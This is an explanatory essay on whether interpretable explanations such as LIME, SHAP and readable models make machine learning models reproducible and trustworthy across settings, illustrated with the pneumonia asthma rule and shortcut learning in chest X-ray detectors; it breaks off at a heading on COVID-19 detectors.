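# Whether interpretable explanations make machine learning models reproducible and trustworthy across settings

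## What is an interpretable explanation, and what would make a model reproducible or trustworthy?

Interpretable machine learning, which many researchers call explainable AI, is the study of how people can understand computer models whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. Statisticians have interpreted the coefficients of linear regressions since the early nineteenth century. Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, dates the field's rapid growth to around 2015. Many people want more from it than understanding. They argue that if a doctor, a bank examiner or a rival laboratory can see why a model gives an output, they can check it, repeat the work behind it, and judge whether the model will hold up in another hospital or country. The strength of that argument depends largely on what "explanation", "reproducible" and "trustworthy"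 mean, and people use all three words loosely.

### What a trained model is

A machine learning model is a function that takes in numbers and returns a number or a label. A hospital model might take in a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, each of which is a *feature*, and return the chance of a complication. The output also depends on adjustable values called parameters, which number a handful in a small scorecard and billions in a large neural network. To train the model, a program starts with random parameters, compares the model's outputs with the known answers for thousands of past cases, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the finished model on cases they held back from training.

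Chance plays a part in this because the program draws the starting values, and often the order of the cases, from a random number generator. Developers can repeat the same draws by fixing the generator's starting point, the *random seed*, but a different seed will usually produce different parameters.

A *setting* is the place, population, equipment and period in which people use a model. The held-back test cases normally come from the same setting as the training cases, so a good test score doesn't show that the model will work in other settings. The model may rely on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *External validation* checks directly whether the model works in another setting by testing it on data from a setting it was not built on.

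### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, in the broad sense, is any human-readable account of why a model gave an output or how it works in general. Sometimes the model itself will do. Take an invented risk score for complications after surgery, on a scale from 0 to 100, where a is 1 if the patient has kidney disease and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the patient smokes and 0 if not:

f = 10 + 20a + 10b + 20ab

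A patient who has no kidney disease and doesn't smoke scores 10. Kidney disease alone adds 20, smoking alone adds 10, and having both adds a further 20, so a patient with both scores 60. People can read this rule directly, so no separate explanation could improve on it. Models like this are called *inherently interpretable*. They include short decision trees, which reach an answer through a few yes-or-no questions. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) calls such models glass boxes and says they are readable because they have few parts and people can compute their predictions by hand. Both properties weaken as models grow. A linear formula with hundreds of terms has a simple form but is still too long for anyone to take in. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should use only readable models, but this is disputed, as much over accuracy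 as over readability.

For a large neural network nobody can do this, so researchers apply a separate method to the finished model to produce a *post hoc explanation*. The most common kind is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. In the attribution, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare this with what is known about flu.

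For images, an attribution is a heatmap, or saliency map, that colours the pixels with the most influence on the output. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed people photographs of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a map of the regions that influenced the score. Many such maps start from the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in one pixel would change the output. The skin-lesion maps used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often plain black, to the photograph.

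A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input, usually a small one, that would have changed the outcome. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. Suppose the hospital flags every patient with a surgery score of 50 or above. A flagged patient who has both problems could learn that without the smoking they would have scored 30 and not been flagged.

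Explanations can also consist of examples. A system may show the three past patients most similar to the current one and what happened to each. Some models use such examples to make the prediction itself. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, finds the most similar past cases and takes their majority answer. For other models the examples are added post hoc, and the similarity a person sees may have little to do with how the model arrived at its output.

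Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also generate written reasons for their outputs. A user who asks why the model recommended a drug gets a fluent paragraph in reply. This paragraph is a *self-explanation*, and it is generated the same way as all the model's other text. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines the network's internal parts to find out what particular groups of artificial neurons compute.

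Most of these examples are *local* explanations, which concern one patient or one photograph. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour across all inputs, for instance by ranking features by their average attribution over thousands of patients. A regulator may want a global explanation to learn what drives a lending model's decisions in general, while a rejected applicant wants to know what drove the decision in their own case, which takes a local explanation.

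### How LIME and SHAP divide up a prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which only needs to run the model and doesn't need access to its internals. LIME first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed or greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original and limiting how many parts the formula can include. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

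In the surgery score example, a patient with both problems has four possible copies, with scores of 60, 30, 20 and 10. If the unaltered patient has a weight of 1, the two copies with one problem removed have weights of ½ each, and the copy with neither has a weight of ¼, the best-fitting linear formula assigns about 33 points to kidney disease and 23 to smoking. With equal weights, it assigns 30 and 20. The user, or whoever wrote the software's default settings, picks the weights. A real input has too many possible copies to try them all, so LIME uses a random sample.

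SHAP is a family of methods that settles the division by a rule from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share the winnings of a joint venture among its members; Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S not containing i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

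Here n is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their real values and the rest are set to some baseline. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

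With two features there are only two orders. Take the patient with both problems (a = b = 1) and compare with a baseline patient who has neither (a = b = 0):

| Order of arrival | Score along the way | Kidney disease adds | Smoking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, then smoking | 10 → 30 → 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Smoking, then kidney disease | 10 → 20 → 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | | **30** | **20** |

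The attributions are 30 and 20, which sum to the rise of 50 from 10 to 60. Each attribution is the feature's separate effect plus half of the 20 points that arise only when both features are present.

Shapley proved that this rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes the result gets nothing, and each member's share of two combined ventures equals the sum of their shares from each. Lundberg and Lee gave a similar proof for additive attributions, and also showed that LIME's linear fit returns Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee Shapley values, which is why the attributions in the first hand-worked fit above add up to about 57 points for a rise of 50.

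The proof does not specify a baseline, though. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use a two-feature case to show that changing the reference point changes the attribution even when the model and prediction stay the same. The same is true of the surgery score. If the patient is compared with someone who has kidney disease but does not smoke, kidney disease gets 0 and smoking gets 30. Both answers are correct, but one explains why this patient scores higher than a healthy person and the other why they score higher than another kidney patient, so an attribution is incomplete unless it states its baseline.

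Without kidney disease, the patient's score would fall by 40, from 60 to 20. If a healthy person developed it, their score would rise by 20. The Shapley value of 30 is the average of these two changes and need not match either one. It also describes only how the formula produces the score. Whether treating kidney disease would prevent complications is a causal question, which Sarpong and Commey keep strictly separate from attribution.

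The number of groups S doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about twenty features, although there are fast exact methods for models made of decision trees. When an exact calculation is impractical, the software estimates the values from a random sample, so a SHAP explanation, like a LIME explanation, can vary by chance even when the model is fixed.

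### Getting the same answer again

People may mean several things when they call a model reproducible. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, distinguish five meanings, each phrased as a question. They wrote the questions about explanations, but the same questions apply to predictions, where the answers can differ. In the table, a pipeline is all the steps from raw data to result.

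| Term | Asked of a model's predictions | Asked of its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does rerunning the pipeline on the same data give the same scores? | Does it give the same list of important features? |
| Replicability | Can others easily run the code and pipeline on data it has not seen? | Can they easily run the explanation step on those data? |
| Stability | How much do the scores move when the data or the algorithm change slightly at random? | How much does the list move? |
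| Reliability | Are the scores close to what really happened to the patients? | Is the list close to the true explanation? |
| Generalisation | Do the scores stay accurate on unseen data? | Does a similar list come out of unseen data? |

A version of the surgery score shows that predictions can reproduce when attributions do not. Suppose that in one hospital, by coincidence, every kidney patient smokes and no one else does. A second team trains a model on the same records and arrives at the formula 10 + 50a. It gives every patient in that hospital the same score as the original formula, 10 or 60, but the attributions change from 30 for kidney disease and 20 for smoking to 50 and 0. Both sets of attributions are correct for their own formulas. When both models are used at a hospital where some kidney patients do not smoke, the original gives those patients a score of 30 and the second gives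 them 60.

Reproducibility in this strict sense is a weak requirement. A team that fixes the random seed and shares its code and data can get exactly the same attribution every time, even if any other seed would have produced a different one. The attribution is then reproducible but unstable. It can also be wrong, because a bug in the code can produce the same error on every run.

People most want an explanation to be reliable, but reliability is the hardest of the five to measure. A patient's outcome eventually shows whether a prediction was right, but no later observation reveals the true explanation of a neural network's output. Gan and colleagues therefore test stability instead, reasoning that an explanation that changes dramatically under small disturbances is unlikely to be right. They found that popular methods are often unstable. Stability does not show that an explanation is right,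 however, since a method that answered "age" for every model would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing.

Other authors use these words differently, sometimes with opposite meanings. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data and code, much as it does for Gan and colleagues, but replicability means that separate studies of the same question, each with its own data, agree. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, defined the two words the other way round until it swapped them in August 2020. According to the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), most published work still appears to rely on the old definitions. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) reviewed the vocabulary in *Reproducibility of Machine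 Learning* and found authors using the same term for different concepts. "Stability" has another meaning too. In Molnar's chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, it means that similar patients get similar explanations from one fixed model, not that one patient gets similar explanations after the team retrains the model.

Reproducibility also depends on how close two results must be to count as the same. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between getting statistically similar values again and reaching the same conclusions under a varied set-up. If a rerun changes the attributions from 30 and 20 to 28 and 22, kidney disease still has the larger attribution. That may be enough for a clinician, but an auditor checking a legal threshold could need the exact figures. A strict rerun may be impossible with commercial language models, because the provider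 can change the model between attempts. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) notes that repeating such studies fits neither of the Association's definitions.

### Trusted or trustworthy, plausible or faithful

Trust is a person's attitude toward a model, while trustworthiness is a property of the model itself. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts a model when they believe it will behave in a particular way and accept the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it is capable of behaving that way. They call the expected behavior a contract and insist that any discussion of trust should state it. For example, "predicts complications accurately" and "does not discriminate by race" are separate contracts, and a model may satisfy only one of them. A contract also includes the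 context in which the model is used. A model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data may do badly on samples with unusual features, so showing that it is trustworthy in one hospital does not establish that it is trustworthy in a hospital in another country.

People may trust an untrustworthy model because its interface looks professional, and they may ignore a trustworthy one. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If it doesn't change, it was based on something else. A related idea is *calibrated* trust, which is confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) places it between overtrust, which exposes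 people to preventable harm, and undertrust, which deprives them of the benefit of a system that works. On this view, an explanation does not succeed just by making doctors more confident, since a good explanation of a poor model should make them less confident.

The kind of trust needed also depends on what someone is deciding. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A surgeon with one patient has to decide whether to trust a prediction, while a hospital about to buy the software has to decide whether to trust the model. A few sensible-looking explanations of single cases are weak evidence that the model will behave reasonably in use.

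Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe two possible sources of warranted trust. The first is the model's track record under a sound evaluation, much as people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. External validation provides this kind of evidence without requiring an explanation. The second is the model's reasoning, when a person understands how the model reaches its outputs and finds that it matches good reasoning on the subject. Explanations are supposed to make this second kind of trust possible, but they can do so only if they show the model's actual reasoning.

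An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model does and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against treating the two as one quality. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The problem is clearest with written explanations. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce similar text, but there is no guarantee that the text reflects how the model reached its prediction.

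People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to a model just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a proven benefit to users is not evidence of faithfulness, and give a hypothetical system as an example. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting was unrelated to how the model worked.

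An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. If the surgery score were badly wrong about smokers, attributing 20 points to smoking would still be faithful to the score. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which it fails. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

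## Why might explanations let people check a model in any field?

A test score shows how often a model was right on a particular set of cases, but it gives much less information about why. No test at the first hospital could have distinguished the two surgery formulas, but anyone who read the second one, 10 + 50a, could have noticed that smoking was missing and asked why. The hope is that explanations will often let people who know a subject catch such mistakes by reading, before the model is used on patients it would harm.

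### The asthma rule

In the best-known example, a project involving several institutions in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and reanalyses some of the data.

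The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up a weight for each feature. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers also tried a program that produces if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

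In fact, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general, which is where the rule came from. The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

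Accuracy on held-out data would not have exposed the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if sent home and 5% die if given intensive care, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The training and test cases both come from hospitals that give asthma patients intensive care. A model that predicts 5% for these patients, below the overall average, matches the test data exactly. It scores better than a model that predicts 20%, which looks four times too high but is the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to send someone home. Testing at another hospital would give the same result if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The 5% prediction would fail only once doctors acted on it and sent asthma patients home, because those patients would no longer get the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

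The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because the networks had learned from similar records, but nobody found the rule inside them. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned it; Caruana (2017) later softened this to "probably". The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they hadn't seen. If pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might have rated them as low risk too, and there was no easy way to check. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which contained the same asthma error, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

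For the 2015 reanalysis, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and a newer kind of readable model:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

People can plot and inspect each f, as a curve for a single feature or a small heatmap for a pair. With 46 features and ten pairs, there were 56 plots. The score is in log odds, so one extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. On 4,352 held-out patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, rates the model as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. These differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the others here.

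Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these too, but wanted to investigate before removing either term. The heart rate curve revealed a problem in the data. In the records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered zero for every normal rate.

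The story is limited evidence for explanations in general because it is one case, told by researchers who develop readable models, and it doesn't show how often reading a model finds or misses such errors. Reading the model worked because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood marker, they might not have questioned it.

### From pneumonia to banks and particle physics

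Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that developers should build all four properties into clinical models from the start. They think interpretability supports the other three. If experts can see which variables drive a prediction, they can compare the model's reasoning with medical knowledge, and auditors have something to examine. One of their examples is their earlier model that predicts tumour volume from gene activity. It groups genes by biological pathway and selects the pathways that matter, which biologists can then investigate. It was at least as accurate as alternatives such as random forests and used far fewer features.

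Bektaş and Gönen ask for external validation as well as interpretability, and for shared code and settings so that other teams can confirm a result. They warn that post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP can mislead, and so prefer inherently interpretable models, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin does. Researchers don't always follow such recommendations. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of studies used any explanation method. Those that did had slightly higher accuracy scores (0.916 against 0.891), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

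A team can rerun a model exactly without understanding it. Understanding matters more when a second team wants to build its own version or find out why its results differ. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) similarly argue in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that scientists need to understand one another's procedures to repeat them, and that a readable analysis is easier to debug. They also say that a high degree of interpretability is unnecessary when physicists train a fast model to imitate a slow simulation, because they can compare the model's outputs with the original. A hospital can't check a model this way because it has no trustworthy simulation of its patients.

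The case studies in *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) show that companies want explanations for several reasons. Engineers monitoring sensors could trace the cause of an anomaly more easily with a readable model. In fraud detection, SHAP gave detailed attributions that were often unstable. Readable models gave steadier rules that non-technical staff could follow, but sometimes missed rare events. For language models that screen job applications, attributions gave only partial insight.

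These qualitative accounts show that people in many industries find explanations useful, but they do not measure how many faults the explanations exposed or whether the models then worked better elsewhere. They also mix two purposes, finding faults and getting people to accept a model. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know what the model really does, whereas a merely plausible explanation could be enough to persuade clinicians to accept it.

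### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

One way to separate the two is to require explanations to make claims that could be proven wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmark scores "behavioral snapshots" and argues that findings about how a model works could add a deeper kind of evaluation if they meet three standards.

A claim is *falsifiable* if some test could prove it wrong. For example, "If we change this patient's asthma entry from yes to no, the predicted risk will rise" is falsifiable because one run of the model could show it to be wrong, whereas "The model uses the patient's history" rules out almost nothing. Lee and colleagues connect this standard with debugging, since a correct claim about the cause of an error should point to a change that fixes it. They cite a knee X-ray model that first predicts clinical concepts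 chosen by experts and then bases its answer on them. When experts corrected the concepts, the model's performance improved significantly.

A claim is *reproducible*, in their sense, if researchers find the same mechanism on every run and when the inputs change, a much broader requirement than getting the same result from the same data. It is *predictive* if it specifies how the model will behave in conditions nobody has tried yet.

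Their main example shows why prediction matters. Spanish usually marks a doctor's gender, so a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" has to choose one, and it picks the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose researchers find an artificial neuron that is active whenever the model makes this choice. Suppose also that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it may respond to men, which would not. Both explanations fit every training example, so repeating the analysis on similar sentences cannot show which is right. Researchers could find out by testing a sentence about a male nurse, for which the two explanations predict different activity.

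Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards. The ratings are their own judgments, and no family meets all three.

| Method | What researchers do | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Train a second network to split a model's internal activity into separate features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Build a model that predicts named concepts first and bases its answer on them | Yes | Maybe | No |
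| Attention | Inspect how strongly the model weights each part of the input | No | No | No |
| Probing | Train a small model to detect a concept in the internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Sparse autoencoders got a low rating because of results like one Lee and colleagues describe, where a feature linked to a language model's refusals in chat-style text did not carry over to ordinary web text. Their argument is therefore about what interpretation could become, and they present it that way.

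### Four conditions

In its strongest form, the argument for explanations is that people can read why a model gives its outputs, judge from this whether it will work in a new setting, and rely on it there if it passes. This conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. It is repeatable, so that another run or a slightly different sample gives much the same explanation.
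3. It bears on how the model will behave in the new setting.
4. The person who reads it acts on it correctly.

If an explanation isn't faithful, a reader who checks it isn't checking how the model actually works. Suppose the pneumonia networks had come with a list of reasons that included age and blood pressure but left out asthma. A doctor would have found nothing to object to, and asthma patients would still have been sent home. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) cautions against requiring post hoc explanations of black-box medical systems, and calls the false sense of insight such explanations can give "ersatz understanding".

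If an explanation changes from one training run to the next, a reader can't tell which version to check. One hospital might see asthma in the explanation and correct the model, while a second hospital that retrains on nearly the same records might not see asthma and so miss the problem. Caruana and colleagues met a mild form of this problem in their model, where predicted risk jumps at about age 86. The jump may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of how the model was fitted. Caruana and colleagues suggested training on another sample to see whether the jump persisted.

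An explanation can be faithful and stable and still leave out what matters in a new setting. "Asthma lowers the score" is true of the model in every hospital, but whether it does harm depends on how a hospital treats asthma patients and what it uses the score for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Insurers want to predict deaths under the usual care, which for asthma patients includes intensive care. The explanation is the same for both uses, so someone who knows the setting has to judge whether the model needs repair.

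The check also depends on who reads the explanation. A doctor might conclude from the asthma rule that asthma protects people. *To explain or not to explain?* lists this confusion of association with cause among the risks of explanations in medicine. Experts can also accept an explanation too easily because it agrees with them. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which laypeople's trust depended on how faithful an explanation was, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research partly by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. They ask researchers to say who is supposed to act, and how. For instance, a developer can delete a bad term, but a clinician may only be able to ignore the score.

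A conclusion that depends on four fairly safe assumptions can still be unreliable. If each condition held for 80% of explanations, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41%. But finding a fault is easier than certifying a model. The researchers could decide to stop because of the asthma rule alone, without understanding the rest of the model. To call a model safe for another hospital, they would have needed to know that the explanation had left out nothing harmful.

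### Trusting the test results instead

Some critics would rather test whether a model works than ask for an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in 2019 by comparing models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by following plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that medicine understands too little about causes to make explanation a condition of trust, and that careful testing is the better guide.

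The disagreement is sharpest when the opaque option is more accurate. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but provides no explanations, and a physician who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain each diagnosis. They expect most people to hesitate to use the tool. Among 1,000 patients, choosing the physician would mean 150 wrong diagnoses instead of 20. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without firm evidence of some offsetting benefit.

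London also reads the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care and that the mistake was using it to predict who would die without that care. London's remedy is to decide exactly what a model is for, check that the data support that use, test the model for it and allow no other use. This seems right but incomplete. The asthma rule alone could not show what would happen to patients who went home, so doctors had to supply that knowledge, but reading the rule prompted them to do so.

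Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubt that current methods can build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. The doctor often can't tell whether a single explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for example, the model may be responding to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels. Ghassemi and colleagues see more use for explanations of a model's general behaviour. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends these for auditing systems for flaws and biases. The asthma rule fits this role well because it described a whole group of patients and the researchers found it before any hospital used the model.

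The main reply to both objections is that tests cover only the cases tested. A second hospital may have different patients, scanners and record-keeping habits. Researchers who studied COVID-19 X-ray models also warned that the same shortcuts can turn up in both internal and external data, the trade outlet HealthExec reported, so a test on outside data can miss them. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. They also dispute the comparison with drugs, arguing that medicine does require some understanding of complex tools. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control.

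Cinà and colleagues would test every model thoroughly and also use explanations to discard implausible ones before a trial begins. In the pneumonia project, a trial that let the neural networks decide whom to admit might well have revealed the asthma error, but through the deaths of asthma patients. Checking the networks' explanations first could have prevented this.

London's proposals already reduce what tests can miss, since they include data from several settings, trials against standard care and monitoring after a model enters use. Explanations have to add something to these measures, and the heart rate curve is a modest example of how they could. Anyone who had seen it could predict problems at a hospital that records normal heart rates as 70 or 80, and could check this on a few old records before the model affected any patients.

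## Can an explanation reveal that a model will fail in a new setting?

People could read the heart rate curve because the pneumonia model was simple enough to plot. The best-known studies of models failing in new hospitals concern neural networks that take X-rays as input, which have no such curve. These networks typically fail because they rely on a shortcut, and an explanation would have to reveal it before the model reaches a hospital where the shortcut stops working.

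### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a developer pools chest X-rays from two hospitals to train a pneumonia detector. The first hospital treats sicker patients, and a third of its images show pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred at the second. Technicians at both hospitals place a small metal marker in the corner of each image to tell left from right, but the markers are different.

Pneumonia appears as a faint cloudiness that varies from patient to patient, while a hospital's marker looks nearly the same in every image, so the network can learn the marker sooner during training. Giving a high risk to images with the first hospital's marker and a low risk to the rest removes much of the error, which leaves less for the network to reduce by learning what pneumonia looks like. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender,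 2026) calls this preference for easy patterns simplicity bias. Known cases include a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reproduces the process under controlled conditions. The researchers put a coloured square in the corner of some training pictures of dogs. As the share of dog pictures with the square rose, the network increasingly mistook ships with the square for dogs and got worse at recognising dogs without it.

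Testing the pneumonia detector on held-out images doesn't reveal its fault, because those images come from the same two hospitals and have the same markers. A network that uses the markers will even score higher than one that uses only the lungs. The fault appears when the detector is used at a third hospital, where the markers are different or unrelated to how many patients are ill.

A heatmap might expose the shortcut earlier. Someone makes a map for one X-ray and sees the strongest colour in the corner, where there is no lung, so they suspect the marker. To check, they paste in the other hospital's marker and see whether the predicted risk changes. This works only if the map is faithful, the image contains the shortcut, the shortcut has a definite location, and the person recognises it as irrelevant.

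### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

The two hospitals in this example resemble a real pair. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. Images labeled as pneumonia made up 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on images it had not seen.

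| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. Two occurred when a network trained at NIH was tested at Mount Sinai and vice versa, and the third was the pooled network's drop in Indiana. The pooled network had the best score at the hospitals it was trained on and the largest drop outside them.

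Much of that 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. In the pooled collection, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A program could ignore the X-ray and rank every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Given a random pneumonia image and a random other image, it would rank them correctly if the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens 73% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both images come from the same hospital and the program can only guess. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test images.

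Ranking patients by hospital cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital. When the researchers scored the pooled network on each hospital separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A developer could have noticed this problem by splitting the internal test results by hospital, without outside data or an explanation.

Zech and colleagues also tested the cause directly by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the rise at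 the training hospitals is large and has no obvious cause other than the difference in pneumonia rates.

In this study, the first warning came from external validation. The researchers made the heatmaps later, for a different network that they had trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. That network was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps showed that the metal markers influenced it strongly, but so did nearly everything else in the images. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem. The heatmaps are weaker evidence about a pneumonia detector than a map of the detector itself, because they show only what it could use.

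Zech and colleagues noticed one clue only when they looked through the images by hand, without either method. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different manufacturer's scanners, and the hospital's archive stored those scanners' images with the colours inverted.

### COVID-19 detectors

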